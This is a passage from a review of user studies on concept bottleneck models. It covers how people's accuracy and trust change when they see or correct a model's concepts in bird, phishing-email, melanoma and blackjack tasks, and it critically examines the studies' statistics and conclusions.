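On the sparrows, fixed concepts seem to have helped in a different way, by persuading people to accept correct answers. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 74% without help, 85% with the answer alone and 90% with fixed concepts. The overall figures imply that when the model was wrong, their accuracy was roughly 70%, 55% and 50%. The differences on the model's mistakes weren't significant, but they give no sign that fixed concepts exposed errors. One possible reason for the contrast with the emails is that people can compare a concept such as "time pressure" with their own experience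 of fraud, while few know what a striped chest indicates about a sparrow.

#### Do people correct the right concepts?

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

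With the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. With the emails, they were about as accurate either way (82% and 83%). The email concepts were vaguer. Two of the researchers, labelling independently, agreed on only 74% of the email labels, compared with 90% for the birds. The email model was also bad at detecting some concepts. In a larger test, it classified over 92% of the emails correctly but found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment.

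Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can beat a model that gives only its answer, especially when people can change the concepts. This rests mainly on one comparison. When they excluded the sparrow participants who had never changed a concept, accuracy in the interactive group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But excluding them undoes the random assignment. The people who changed concepts may have been more careful, and the answer-only group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails, but care may matter more when people have to inspect an unfamiliar bird.

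They also excluded 38% of the sparrow participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without help. These exclusions probably don't explain the benefit of the model's help, because removing inattentive people from the unaided group should, if anything, improve that group's results.

### Skin specialists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested corrections with experts in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 clinical concepts gave a second opinion. All twelve could change its concept scores with sliders, and seven did. The model was right on 70% of the photographs.

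When the experts didn't change the scores, they agreed with the model 81% of the time, 11 points above its accuracy. When they changed scores, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time, which is close to its accuracy. Furby and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of too much trust, and infer that making corrections helps people trust a model about as much as its accuracy justifies.

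Low agreement may have led to the corrections instead of the other way round, because an expert who disagrees with a diagnosis has a reason to open the sliders. The model may also have been right more than 70% of the time on the photographs where nobody saw a reason to change anything, in which case 81% agreement would not be excessive. Experts who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of their photographs and the others on 78.0%, so corrections made no visible difference to diagnostic accuracy.

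In the study by Furby and colleagues, experts' agreement with the model's final prediction was 66%, the same as before the corrections. The paper also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points, but for that figure they counted an expert as agreeing if the diagnosis matched either the original prediction or a later one, so it could hardly have fallen.

The corrections generally made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's own diagnoses did not improve. Koh and colleagues had found large improvements when they copied in true values from the dataset. When experts made the changes instead, only 14 of the 93 altered the model's diagnosis, and about half were experiments with a slider rather than corrections of a mistake.

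In the other half of the study, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Its concepts included the value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the model recommended the best move 99% of the time and the other 81%. The table shows how often the players made the best move themselves. In a first game without advice, they did so 74.4% of the time.

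| What the players saw or did | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play with both versions, and the combined effect was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Changing them seems to have helped with the less accurate model, where there was more to correct, but the effect was not significant across all players.

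Players also agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (87%, compared with 77% when they didn't). Furby and colleagues warn that this can be unjustified trust, because players of the accurate version didn't play better as a result. But agreeing more with a model that is right 99% of the time is sensible, and the gap between 83.8% and 86.6% is within the margin of error. Each group had only 13 players, and the table splits two of the groups further.

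Bogani and colleagues add that sliders work poorly for yes-or-no concepts, because it is unclear what it means for the dealer's card to be 40% a ten. The skin study also had no group that saw only the model's diagnosis, so it can't show whether the concepts themselves helped.

### When is a person with an explanation better than the model?

These studies show people many more mistakes than a good model would make. The model was wrong 50% of the time in the radiologists' task, 30% in the skin specialists' task and 20% in the sparrow and email tasks. Researchers need enough mistakes to measure whether people notice them, but the share of mistakes also affects whether human judgement improves on the model.

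Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and people are right with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)b,$$

which is higher than the model's own accuracy only if

$$p<\frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

For the sparrows with fixed concepts, $a$ is 0.90 and $b$ is about 0.5, so the limit is about 83%. It is about 84% for the sparrows with concepts that people could change and for the emails with fixed concepts. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 88% of the time after seeing the sparrow concepts, so they would do better to copy the model's answers. They might trust a better model more, but without feedback they would have no easy way to know that it was better.

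This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but for a doctor, catching one missed melanoma may be worth a few unnecessary biopsies. None of these studies measured whether such trade-offs were worthwhile. The calculation also applies only to people like the participants. The large samples consist of lay people with little at stake, and the two groups of medical experts had 18 members in total. Birds are a convenient test because most people know little about them, but that also makes them a poor guide to how a specialist would use an explanation.

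The sparrow study also avoided a difficulty that real users would face. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. They also trained the concept encoder without any pictures of the two species, so it couldn't have memorised their features. Participants could therefore look at the chest, see whether it was striped, and correct the model if it was wrong. But a CBM trained on CUB in the usual way can report a striped chest because it has recognised the species, and its score may hardly change when the chest is covered. If the chest is striped, a careful user will find nothing to correct, even though the model barely relied on the chest.
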